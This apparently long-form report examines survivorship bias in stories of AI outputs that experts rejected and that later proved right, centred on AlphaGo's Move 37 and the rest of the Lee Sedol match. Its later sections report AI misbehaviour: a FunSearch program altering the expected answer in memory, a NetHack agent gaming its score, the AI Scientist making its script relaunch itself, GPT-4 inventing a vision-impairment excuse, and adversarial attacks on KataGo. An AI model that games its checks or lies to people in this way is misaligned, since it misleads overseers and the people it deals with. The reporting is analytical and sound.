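# Survivorship Bias in Stories of Surprising AI Moves That Proved Right

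## Move 37 and the general lesson drawn from it

AlphaGo is a Go-playing program built by DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. The match is best known for the 37th move of the second game, which strong players took for a mistake, though AlphaGo went on to win that game. People have since told the story as a reason to stay open to AI outputs that look wrong. It may be a good reason, but the story became famous because the odd move worked, and hardly anyone retells the cases in which an expert called an odd output an error and was correct. This selective retelling invites survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter and stayed visible.

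The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft when only those that had flown home could be inspected. Suppose the returning bombers have many holes in the fuselage and few in the engines. The armour belongs on the engines, because enemy fire hits engines too, and bombers hit there tend not to return. In the popular version, Wald explains this to a room of officers who wanted to armour the fuselage instead. His memoranda contain the calculation but do not describe such a meeting.

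### What happened on 10 March 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and roughly speaking the one who fences off more of the board wins. Players count lines from the nearest edge. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) repeats a saying among players that the fourth line gives influence over the rest of the board, the third gives territory, and the second gives only defeat. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. In exchange, the opponent gets safe territory along that edge. This exchange is acceptable if the pressed stone is on the third line. If it is on the fourth, the shoulder hit lands on the fifth and the opponent's territory is one line deeper, which players were taught was too much to give away. In an interview reprinted in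 *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who headed the AlphaGo team, says that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit on the fifth.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9-dan) professional commenting live in English, took Move 37 for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a commentary written between the second and third games. Redmond then called it a very surprising move, and the co-host, Chris Garlock, chuckled and admitted to having thought it a mistake. *Stonefight* was harsher at first, judging it a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, which emeraldemon opened for the game, one player passed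 on hearsay that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, had laughed at a move that was probably this one. A player in the same thread argued that Takemiya, a professional with a taste for huge centres, would have approved, so the verdict was not quite unanimous.

Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, was also watching. He had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 the previous October and then advised its builders. His notes appear in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. He wrote that he could not understand the move, though he saw nothing wrong with it globally, and he recalled going from confusion through shock to delight. It took him about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the others. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to find a reply. According to Fan, Lee was already outside smoking when the stone was played. More dramatic retellings have him leaving the room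 in shock, and one of the live commentators guessed that he had gone to wash his face.

Accounts of move 37 usually cite a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned from expert games to predict which move a human would play next, and Google reported after the match that it gave move 37 about that chance. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the day after the game that the move had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and that the program's analysis of the variations then made it the first choice. The figure therefore measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which beat the program, got the same figure.

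Opinion of the move changed quickly. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, called it a creative shoulder hit on the day it was played. A day later, Redmond called the whole game exquisite. Lee said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo being merely a machine, and Google DeepMind still displays his words. Gu Li, whether or not he had laughed, helped Fan Hui write the detailed commentaries on the match that DeepMind published that September, as Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*. The story reached its finished form for the tenth anniversary, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake and that it "proved to be decisive".

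"Decisive" is probably too strong. *Stonefight* denied at the time that the move had won the game, citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game. But the professionals were in a poor position to judge, because they could not tell who was ahead at a stage when AlphaGo's own evaluation already favoured AlphaGo, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Later analysis supports the move itself fairly well. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) notes that KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played on the same point.

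The rest of this report uses four terms. A surprising output is an AI's move, answer or design that a competent expert would not have expected and finds hard to justify when it appears. A rejection is an expert's judgement, before the outcome is known, that such an output is wrong. An override is a rejection that someone acts on, so the AI's output goes unused. A vindication is a later finding that a rejected output was right. Move 37 was a surprising output, some of the people watching rejected it, and based on later analysis it counts as a vindication. But nobody overrode it, because the DeepMind programmer at the board was there to place AlphaGo's stones and the doubters could only watch. If one of them had been able to substitute a normal move, the story of Move 37 would not exist.

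### Three lessons of different strength

People draw at least three lessons from this, and the lessons need very different amounts of evidence.

The mildest lesson is that an AI can be right where experts are sure it is wrong. Google drew roughly this conclusion a few days after the game, writing that AlphaGo could find solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider", and hoping for the same in other fields. Silver calls the move a clear instance of computer creativity. Dharna and colleagues argue that the move and similar cases from poker and other games show that systems trained by reward can produce new knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It classes the move as exploratory creativity, which means finding something new within an existing space of ideas, and puts it in the lower levels of the philosopher Margaret Boden's scheme.

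One sound case is enough to show that something can happen, so survivorship bias doesn't weaken the claim, however many failures have been forgotten. The only minor problem is the word "sure", since much of the recorded reaction to move 37 was bafflement rather than firm rejection.

A more demanding lesson is that experts should check more before they reject. Song Taegon, a Korean 9-dan, came close to stating it after the fourth game, when he observed that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad (quoted in Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Baker and Fan describe another game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, a plan most players "would reject" instantly, and slowly built a winning advantage from it. They also quote Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, who felt that no move was unplayable anymore.

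A Go player can easily follow this advice, because trying out a strange opening takes an evening. In other fields, checking an output can take a laboratory months of work. Whether more checking is worthwhile depends on how often rejected outputs turn out to be right, and a single success is not enough to estimate that rate.

The strongest lesson that could be drawn from move 37 is that experts should defer more, letting the AI's output stand even when they think it wrong and cannot verify it. It is hard to find anyone who explicitly argues this from the move. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) come closest in a position paper, *Domain-Level Explainability*. They cite the move, along with the play of a video-game system called OpenAI Five, as grounds for expecting superhuman strategies in real applications as well. They point out that an expert would have to delegate to such a system without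 being able to check its advice completely, and that intuition is a poor guide in very complex domains. However, they argue for building systems that would deserve deference, and they tie trust to two conditions. The system must be robust, meaning that it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings shift, and it must offer explanations that an expert in the field can follow. They judged that existing methods met neither condition for complex strategic problems.

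Go players came to treat AlphaGo as an authority. Fan Hui saw it as a perfect teacher, according to a July 2016 report in the American Go E-Journal. Its match results made this reasonable. AlphaGo beat Fan 5–0, Lee 4–1, and, in 2017, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0. Those scores include the game it lost. The case for learning from the program would have been about as strong without move 37.

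So nobody seems to seriously defend the strongest lesson as a general thesis. Its force comes from how people use the phrase "Move 37". Hassabis writes in the anniversary piece that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. People don't use the phrase for surprising outputs that turned out to be worthless.

### The cell the stories come from

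Every AI output that an expert judges can be sorted by what the expert decided and whether the output was right.

| | AI output was right | AI output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert accepts** | A good output goes into use | An error slips through |
| **Expert rejects** | A mistaken rejection, and a vindication if anyone finds out | A correct rejection |

Move 37 belongs in the lower left cell, as does every other story in which a machine proves the experts wrong, because such stories require experts to reject an output that was right. The upper left cell holds the routine cases, in which experts accepted a right output. The lower right cell holds correct rejections of wrong outputs, which make poor anecdotes. AlphaGo's mistakes in games 4 and 5, for example, never became known by name as Move 37 did. The upper right cell does have famous stories, about people who trusted a machine and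 regretted it. These are a fair warning against trusting too easily, but they concern acceptances, so they don't show how good experts are at rejecting outputs.

The two stronger lessons depend on the whole lower row, because they depend on the vindication rate, the share of experts' rejections of surprising outputs that turn out to be mistaken. Suppose there have been only ten vindications, all publicly known. If experts had rejected twenty surprising outputs in all, they would have been wrong half the time, and there would be a real case for deferring. If they had rejected ten thousand, they would have been wrong once in a thousand times and should mostly carry on as before. The same ten stories would be public in both cases, so the stories alone can't reveal the rate. The correct rejections are the missing data, like the bombers that did not come back in Wald's example.

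Survivorship bias also hides some correct outputs, because the lower left cell includes ones that an expert overrode and nobody ever tried. Counting them would raise the true vindication rate. A collection of vindications is therefore a bad guide to that rate, even for someone who suspects that experts are too strict.

### When the expert's judgement trains the AI

The same four cells also matter when people's judgements go into building an AI system. Developers commonly adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare its answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer, so a rater's habits can end up in the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this training changes the same weights (the model's internal numbers) that hold its knowledge and skills, rather than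 adding a filter that someone could later remove.

If a model gives a hundred unfamiliar answers and ten are right, a rater who rejects them all is correct ninety times, but the model learns to avoid unfamiliar answers, including good ones. A rater who is impressed by move 37 and accepts them all rewards ninety errors and teaches the model to favour unfamiliar answers. Both raters treat right and wrong answers alike, so their approval carries no information about which unfamiliar answers are right, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not help. The same is true of a supervisor who blocks every unexpected action by an AI agent, or approves every one.

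AlphaGo largely avoided this problem. It began by imitating human experts, then improved by playing against itself, where the reward was winning under the rules of Go. No professional graded its moves one by one. A professional who did would probably have marked down a fifth-line shoulder hit. Many of the tasks people now give to AI have no such final score, so the rater's acceptance or rejection has to serve as the score.

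## The surprising moves of the AlphaGo match, including the mistakes

AlphaGo also played surprising moves in Seoul that were bad, and the game records include them along with move 37. AlphaGo's moves were played regardless of what experts thought of them, and anyone can still replay all five games. According to a player in the emeraldemon thread who had heard a developer say so on air, DeepMind used one version of the program for the whole match, so the good and bad moves came from the same system. The match is a rare case with a complete record, meaning a log that keeps every case of a defined kind, including failures.

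The match record includes every move, but nobody asked the commentators to assess each one. They discussed whatever struck them, and only part of that discussion reached print. The tally below therefore covers only moves that were documented as surprising, and it omits any odd move that nobody remarked on.

### Games 1 to 3

AlphaGo had played fairly calmly against Fan Hui, but it started a fight early in game 1, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). The commentators thought Lee could manage the complications. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retelling by the Go school Go Magic, says they were too hopeful and cites modern engine analysis that has AlphaGo comfortable from very early on. Later in the game AlphaGo placed a stone on the 3-3 point in the upper left, three lines in from both edges. The emeraldemon thread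 didn't settle whether this was a good move. One player, who had been talking to professionals, said it was not, while another recalled that Redmond had expected a neighbouring point but had thought the timing correct.

Besides move 37, game 2 had another kind of surprise near the end, when AlphaGo gave away points for no visible reason. Many commentators called one of these moves a mistake. Irpan (2016), an AI researcher who barely played Go, posted notes after each game and later republished them almost unedited, so that knowing the result would not influence them. In the notes on game 2, Irpan explained that AlphaGo was built to pick the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Giving up a few points to remove uncertainty is correct play under that objective. For example, AlphaGo would choose a move that wins by one point 90% of the time over a move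 that wins by ten points 80% of the time.

Irpan's rule of thumb from this is that if the program wins, an apparent endgame mistake was probably a move of this kind. The rule is sensible, but a commentator has to know who is ahead to use it, and in game 2 the professionals could not tell. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances kept rising through the second half.

The British Go Association picked out an "elephant move" from game 3, a diagonal jump of two points that AlphaGo used to extend its position while Lee was attacking. The attack petered out. The move was unusual, but it seems to have drawn admiration from the start, so it isn't a case of experts getting it wrong.

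### Game 4: the error that experts let pass

Lee had already lost the match when game 4 began on 13 March. AlphaGo, playing Black, built a large framework in the centre and, by Go Magic's estimate, led by about ten points. Then Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones). Gu Li called it "God's move" on the Chinese broadcast. Redmond called it really brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

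AlphaGo took its usual minute or so and replied with move 79, one point away from the reply that would have held. The error lost AlphaGo the game, but experts mostly failed to reject the move. Irpan noted that some professional commentators had been considering the same reply. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread that apetresc opened (2016), a member reported that An Younggil, a professional, admitted missing the stronger answer while watching.

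AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning showed no early sign of the mistake either. This estimate came from the value network, the part of the program that evaluated board positions. Hassabis tweeted that the mistake came at move 79 but that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well and only came to a "realisation" at about move 87. He then explained that both words referred to the value network's output, as NPR reported in *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The estimate was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87, after AlphaGo had taken four turns, including the mistake.

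Players in the forum thread tried to explain the delay. AlphaGo's search concentrates on moves it rates as likely, and it had rated move 78 as extremely unlikely. One member suggested that the program had almost no earlier analysis to draw on when the move came. Another answered that more thinking time would probably not have helped, since the estimate stayed high for several more moves and the problem must have been too many moves ahead for the search to find. Irpan doubted that anyone, including DeepMind, would ever have more than reasonable theories.

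After move 87, AlphaGo played a run of moves so poor that Irpan, who had played only about ten games of Go, could tell that one of them was awful. The explanation Irpan trusted most is that AlphaGo aimed to win, whatever the margin. Once it rated its position as losing, quiet moves that limited the damage still led to a loss. A wild move would win if the opponent answered it badly, so it scored higher, even when the right answer was obvious to any human. Lee answered each wild move correctly, and AlphaGo's position got worse each time. Irpan had seen the same behaviour in a small test with noughts and crosses, where a program using this type of search faced two threats at once. It blocked neither and made two in a row somewhere else, because its best chance was to get another turn.

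These moves were bad and looked bad, but experts were slow to say so. At the press conference afterwards, a journalist told Hassabis that experts had thought the moves made no sense but were "hesitant to question AlphaGo". Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* gives the likely reason. Commentators had wondered throughout the match whether AlphaGo's odd moves were mistakes, and usually the moves had turned out to be merely unusual. Game 4 came only three days after move 37, but people had apparently already learned to doubt their own judgement that a move was bad, even though this time it was correct.

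The journalist then asked what would happen in medicine if a system recommended something that looked like a mistake and people assumed it saw a bigger picture. Hassabis replied, in Irpan's paraphrase, that AlphaGo was a prototype playing a game, and that health care would require stringent testing. This is a fair answer about when to release a medical system, but it doesn't tell a doctor what to do when a system that has tested well, as AlphaGo had before game 4, recommends something bizarre.

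I would be unfair to the commentators to suggest they had an easy call.

AlphaGo's win estimate would have helped the commentators tell its good odd moves from its bad ones, because the estimate was steady or rising during the earlier odd moves and had collapsed by the ones after move 87. But the commentators had to guess the estimate from the moves, as Irpan noticed them doing in game 5. The estimate also would not have helped with move 79, when it was high and wrong.

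### Lee's move 78 under later analysis

Redmond reviewed the game that night and the next day and became convinced that the brilliant move, a wedge, did not work, as Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. Kim Myungwan and Haylee, who commentated on the American Go Association's stream, had already failed to find a way to make it work against correct play, according to the apetresc thread. Later engine analysis supported these conclusions. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after the wedge, and Go Magic also has Black winning comfortably.

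Still, Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, gave a good defence of Lee's wedge, arguing that it was the best move available and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong, and so not just a trick. A player ten points behind needs the opponent to err. The move deserves its fame as a practical choice, but it won because AlphaGo answered it badly.

Hassabis's account became more flattering after the game. During play he tweeted about AlphaGo's mistake. Afterwards, according to DW, he told reporters that AlphaGo had been doing well but that Lee's fantastic play had "pressured" it into some mistakes. One forum member noticed the change and attributed it to good public relations, which seems about right. Praising the wedge is generous to Lee, but can make readers forget that AlphaGo had a sound reply available.

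### Game 5: a mistake in a game that AlphaGo won

DeepMind's official commentary on the last game includes AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning at several points, so readers can compare the surprising moves with those estimates. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Game 5*, report an estimate of 56% after move 26. They had not imagined move 40, a jump towards the centre, but once they saw it they all agreed that it was right, without needing to wait for the result.

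A fight then broke out in a corner. In Go, a player captures a stone or group by filling the last empty point next to it. AlphaGo seemed to be winning the fight, and many live commentators had already found a problem for Lee. But at move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange after which its own group died. The group fell to a tesuji, a clever local tactic, in which the attacker sacrifices a few stones to take away the other side's empty points. *Part 10* (2016), a blog review of the game, points out that this tactic is common in the human games AlphaGo had trained on.

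Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" and didn't know a known tesuji. He later added that Lee's follow-up was probably better than the program had predicted. *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human* (BuzzFeed News) reports that Redmond joked on air that AlphaGo might be remembering game 4 and getting a bit upset. Redmond estimated that the mistake lost AlphaGo only about five points.

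Google's account of the game, which Hassabis signed after the win, is more favorable to AlphaGo than the tweet. It describes an early move that "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move", but includes no analysis of the corner to support that reading. The same post also quotes Redmond on what looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. Redmond names move 48, ten moves earlier in the same fight, so the experts did not quite agree on where AlphaGo went wrong. The obvious change since the tweet was that AlphaGo had won. Even then, Hassabis's view had not changed completely, as he still said at the press conference that AlphaGo had missed a tesuji.

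Fan and colleagues, who had AlphaGo's data, called the choice "foolish" from the human perspective of seeking the best moves, but found that AlphaGo's win estimate had barely changed. They thought the dead stones kept some value because they allowed a large move at 60 that would have failed earlier. The estimate was above 70% by move 68, 84% by move 90 and 92% by move 144. Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind.

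The estimate may have stayed steady because the loss was small, as Fan and colleagues suggest. It may also have stayed steady because AlphaGo's search never found the line that would have won the fight, so the estimate never included that gain and did not fall when the chance was lost. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to secure the win, which fits the second explanation. Both explanations may be partly true. The value network helped choose the move, so its steady estimate afterwards is weak evidence that the move was good. In game 4, the same network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning just after AlphaGo made its losing error.

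Fan and colleagues also suggest that the mistake may have helped AlphaGo win. Lee had gone "from hell to paradise", and they think a feeling of superiority led him to play safe twenty moves later, when he would normally have fought. They suspect that he regretted this safe move more than any other in the match.

People have nonetheless retold game 5 as a vindication. Chagnon's *Flesh, Blood, and Ego*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut, calls it perhaps the best lesson machines have ever taught humans. It describes the analysts all agreeing that AlphaGo was making errors and some of the audience laughing, before the program won. But the win doesn't show that the particular moves the analysts criticised were good, and they were right about move 58. The essay also says the software seemed to have learned from Lee's move 78 the day before, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that DeepMind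 kept the same version for the whole match.

### The tally

The table lists AlphaGo's documented surprises. A dash means that none of the accounts discussed here gives the information.

| Move | Commentators and players at the time | AlphaGo's win estimate | Later engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, early fight | Complex, but manageable for Lee | – | AlphaGo comfortable from very early on |
| Game 1, 3-3 point | Divided | – | – |
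| Game 2, move 37 | Some took it for a mistake, then praised it | Rising in the second half of the game | KataGo makes one exchange first, then plays the same move |
| Game 2, endgame moves that gave up points | Many called one a mistake | Rising | – |
| Game 3, elephant move | Admired | – | – |
| Game 4, move 79 | Not obviously wrong; some considered it themselves | About 70% | KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead |
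| Game 4, moves after 87 | Senseless, but experts hesitated to say so | Collapsed at move 87 | – |
| Game 5, move 40 | Surprising, and right once seen | 56% at move 26, above 70% by move 68 | – |
| Game 5, move 58 | A bad mistake, worth perhaps five points | Barely changed | – |

Experts rejected the moves in four of these rows, if their hesitant verdict on the late moves of game 4 counts. AlphaGo was right about move 37, and probably about the endgame moves in game 2, since it was playing to win, not to win by a large margin. The experts were right about move 58 and the late moves of game 4.

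The two-to-two split doesn't show how often surprising moves prove right, because some rows cover one move and others cover several, and every row is here because somebody thought it worth mentioning. Still, someone who knew only about move 37 would have guessed a very different split.

The gaps in the last column are easy to fill, because KataGo is free to download and the game records are public. Few other fields could go back and test the alternative to a past decision, as a hospital would have to do by giving last year's patients the other treatment.

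### What a win shows about a single move

The result of game 5 reflects all 140 of AlphaGo's moves together. It shows that AlphaGo's mistakes did less damage than Lee's. If a game's result determined whether each move in it was good, move 58 would be as good as move 37, Lee's wedge would be sound, and every good move AlphaGo made in game 4 would count as bad.

Engine analysis is much better evidence, because it compares one move with the alternatives in the same position. But much of KataGo's design comes from AlphaGo, so its near-agreement with move 37 is weaker evidence than an unrelated expert's agreement. The verdict on move 78 is better supported, because Redmond and other humans had reached it without KataGo.

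The engines also choose moves by different criteria. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse explained that KataGo estimates the score as well as the chance of winning and uses both to choose its moves. It therefore favors moves that win by a few more points, whereas the margin of victory didn't affect AlphaGo's choices. If KataGo gave AlphaGo's endgame in game 2 a lower rating, the reason might be this difference rather than a mistake by AlphaGo.

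### Errors in stronger programs

AlphaGo was a prototype, and later programs play far better. Researchers have still found positions in which a strong program makes a mistake that a human can easily see. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* presents games in which a program trained specifically to beat KataGo does so while playing badly by ordinary standards.

In one of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% by move 9. The attacker then spent more than a hundred moves surrounding a group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed loop. KataGo didn't play the moves that would have saved the group. Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level player on the team, judged that these moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's normal strength, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them too. In another game, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% to below 1%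 in one turn. The team also analysed positions from five games, and KataGo failed to find the correct move even with a search of a billion steps.

An expert who overrode KataGo there would have been right, however certain its evaluation looked. Such positions are normally very rare, though, and it took a purpose-built opponent to produce them reliably. Morse says that KataGo's developers have since trained it on these positions and that the obvious version of the trap no longer works. He expects that many other weaknesses exist, and says this one became famous because humans could understand it. The same selection affects stories of failure generally. A program's other errors may be harder to see, so the known blind spots probably make experts look better at spotting errors than they are.

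The most prominent recent match reveals less about errors than its headlines suggest. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so even in his best game KataGo recovered about seven points of his lead. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Morse adds that the organisers had not switched on its mode for handicap games or let it calculate during Shin's turns, and that the old blind spot played no part in Shin's wins. Shin would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently even with two stones, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026).

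In the game Shin lost, KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that the move "may have been about a one-point mistake", but it also made a month of his preparation useless, and he never got to play the game he wanted, as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. If he is right, a slightly bad move helped KataGo win, much as Lee's wedge had helped Lee ten years earlier. Morse found that KataGo would choose the move extremely rarely under the match settings. A retelling that mentioned only the strange move and the victory would make it sound like another move 37.

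According to Morse, Shin has sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error in commentaries on his own championship games, and given the move he believes is correct. Morse himself once thought KataGo had overlooked a tactic some fifty moves ahead in a game it played against itself. But the person who had run the game still had the data, which showed that KataGo had found the tactic and played into it anyway, as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

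## Which surprising outputs become stories

For most AI outputs, outsiders have no data like those that corrected Morse about KataGo. They hear of an output only if somebody produced it, noticed it, investigated it, settled whether it was right and told the story, and other people then repeated it. Cases drop out at every step. Ordinary errors, which look wrong, are wrong and are quickly discarded, tend to drop out earlier than successes.

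### Following one output through the filter

In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to design experiments in quantum optics, which deals with individual particles of light, or photons. Photons are entangled when their properties depend on one another so closely that nobody can fully describe one without the others. The dimension of the entanglement is the number of linked alternatives. For example, a three-dimensional pair might be both red, both green or both blue. Krenn gave the program two crystals and enough resources for two three-dimensional pairs, and assumed that the limit was three times three, or nine, dimensions.

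Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the program assembled virtual lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory parts at random, calculated the state that would come out, and reported it only if it had the right kind of entanglement. Random assembly must have produced a great many useless designs, but Krenn had no reason to look at them. Many search programs work like this. In FunSearch, a DeepMind system that made progress on an old problem in combinatorics, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Wrong outputs get past such an evaluator mostly by exploiting flaws in it. One program written by FunSearch found the correct answer's address in memory and altered the answer to make it easier to match.

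Automatic cuts can remove good outputs too. Simulations of walking robots usually restart once the torso drops below a set height, because a fallen robot rarely makes further progress. Dharna and colleagues report that when one team removed this rule, its robot immediately fell over and then moved along on its hips, with both feet almost always off the ground. The team had assumed that no robot could move forward without its feet touching the floor.

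Krenn came back after a week to find a ten-dimensional state. A result above the supposed maximum is hard to overlook, whereas a bad design with a bad score looks like all the others. But people overlook good results too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from a field in which programs copy, mutate and select candidate solutions, as nature does with organisms. In one, the doctoral student Carole Knibbe mentioned to a bioinformatician in a corridor that genome size in her simulations varied with the mutation rate, even in the non-coding parts. She called this trivial, but he said it was a scoop, since no model had predicted it for the non-coding parts. In another project, a master's student took a real effect for an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting explained it. Both findings were nearly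 missed, so researchers have presumably missed others.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, then spent several days discussing the result. People spend that long on a result when they think they might learn something from it. If an output is plainly bad, it is easier to fix the program and run it again, and Lehman and colleagues say this is what usually happens. They also describe a case that must have looked rather like Krenn's at first. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists correctly rejected this and patched their energy model. The next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

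The result that had seemed impossible to Krenn was correct. He had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second does, and quantum mechanics allows both possibilities at once. The crystal the photons came from therefore becomes another property that can be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated the underlying technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know of it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement.

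Calculation and some reading were enough to settle the matter. Another vindication took even less work. Babak Hodjat's team had a program evolve rules for routing a signal, and its solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected a bug and tested every possible case, and the solution passed them all. Ordinary errors are often even quicker to settle. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved optical system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The problem was obvious without building it. An error spotted in seconds usually leaves nothing to write up, although this one was absurd enough to be recorded. Surprises that nobody ever settles are also hard to tell as stories, because they have no ending.

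Krenn and his co-authors published their explanation in 2017. They generalised the technique by hand, and a number sequence in their results led them to a link with graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory. Errors rarely get this much follow-up. Lehman and colleagues write that surprises go unpublished because surprise is subjective, because it is often beside the point of the research, and because papers conventionally present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. The last reason affects errors most, since a surprising success can become the final experiment. The combined effect of all these steps is the reporting ratio, which is how many times likelier a vindication is than a correct rejection to become a story.

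The last step in becoming a story is repetition. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, remembers entire articles about Move 37, and even T-shirts. People repeat alarming stories just as eagerly, and both kinds of story tend to lose their awkward details. In 2023 the press reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had hired a person to get past a website's test for robots. Dharna and colleagues point out that, according to the fuller report, researchers suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and passed the messages along. The model did make up its own excuse, that it had a vision impairment.

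### What two collections of anecdotes contain

If errors simply vanished, *AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, would be full of triumphs. In fact most of its 26 stories are about AI systems doing something their makers did not want. Sorted by what happened, they come out roughly like this:

| What happened | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A surprising success | 6 | Krenn's ten-dimensional state |
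| A system reached its goal or score in an unwanted way | 19 | A racing boat that circled a lagoon collecting points |
| Neither | 1 | A language model remarked that a test looked like a test |
| An ordinary error | 0 | – |

A few of these cases are borderline, but the count of zero ordinary errors is fairly secure. The closest is an episode in the story of the AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research. The system edited a script to make the script relaunch itself, and the script kept relaunching until it crashed.

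Not all six successes are vindications either. Move 37 is a vindication. Krenn's result is close, though he doubted it more than he rejected it. Strong poker players had long avoided very large bets because they associated them with bad players, until the program Libratus used such bets to beat top professionals. The other successes mostly surprised people who had never called them wrong.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, says that a program called Diplodocus got very good results by playing Germany as a naval power. He suspects that copying this strategy would improve his average, but he won't play the full opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

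The 19 unwanted successes are mostly correct rejections that did become stories. In the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, and it succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time. They then found that it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. The scoring software counted a monster that looked like the Oracle. The high score drew attention to the error, the researchers had to understand it before they could trust their results, and it is funny. None of this would be true of an agent that wandered around and died, so the claim that errors vanish holds mainly for ordinary errors.

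Which stories end up in a collection depends partly on how people gathered them. Dharna and colleagues posted a call to their networks and on social media, asking for surprises, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers they thought might have a story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new and first-hand, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will blackmail or deceive someone.

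Lehman and colleagues compiled the earlier collection for a different purpose, to persuade biologists, among others, that digital evolution is creative. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Of its 27 headed entries (some hold more than one anecdote), 11 concern badly specified goals or software bugs, and 16 concern solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature. The balance is roughly the reverse of the later collection's, although Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both.

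The shift from mostly pleasant to mostly unpleasant surprises in eight years probably reflects differences between the collections rather than a change in AI, since the organisers covered different fields and asked for different things. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is a goal that fails to capture what the researcher meant, yet only five of the 27 entries in the earlier collection fall under that heading. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better guide than either collection.

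### The fusion controller's coils

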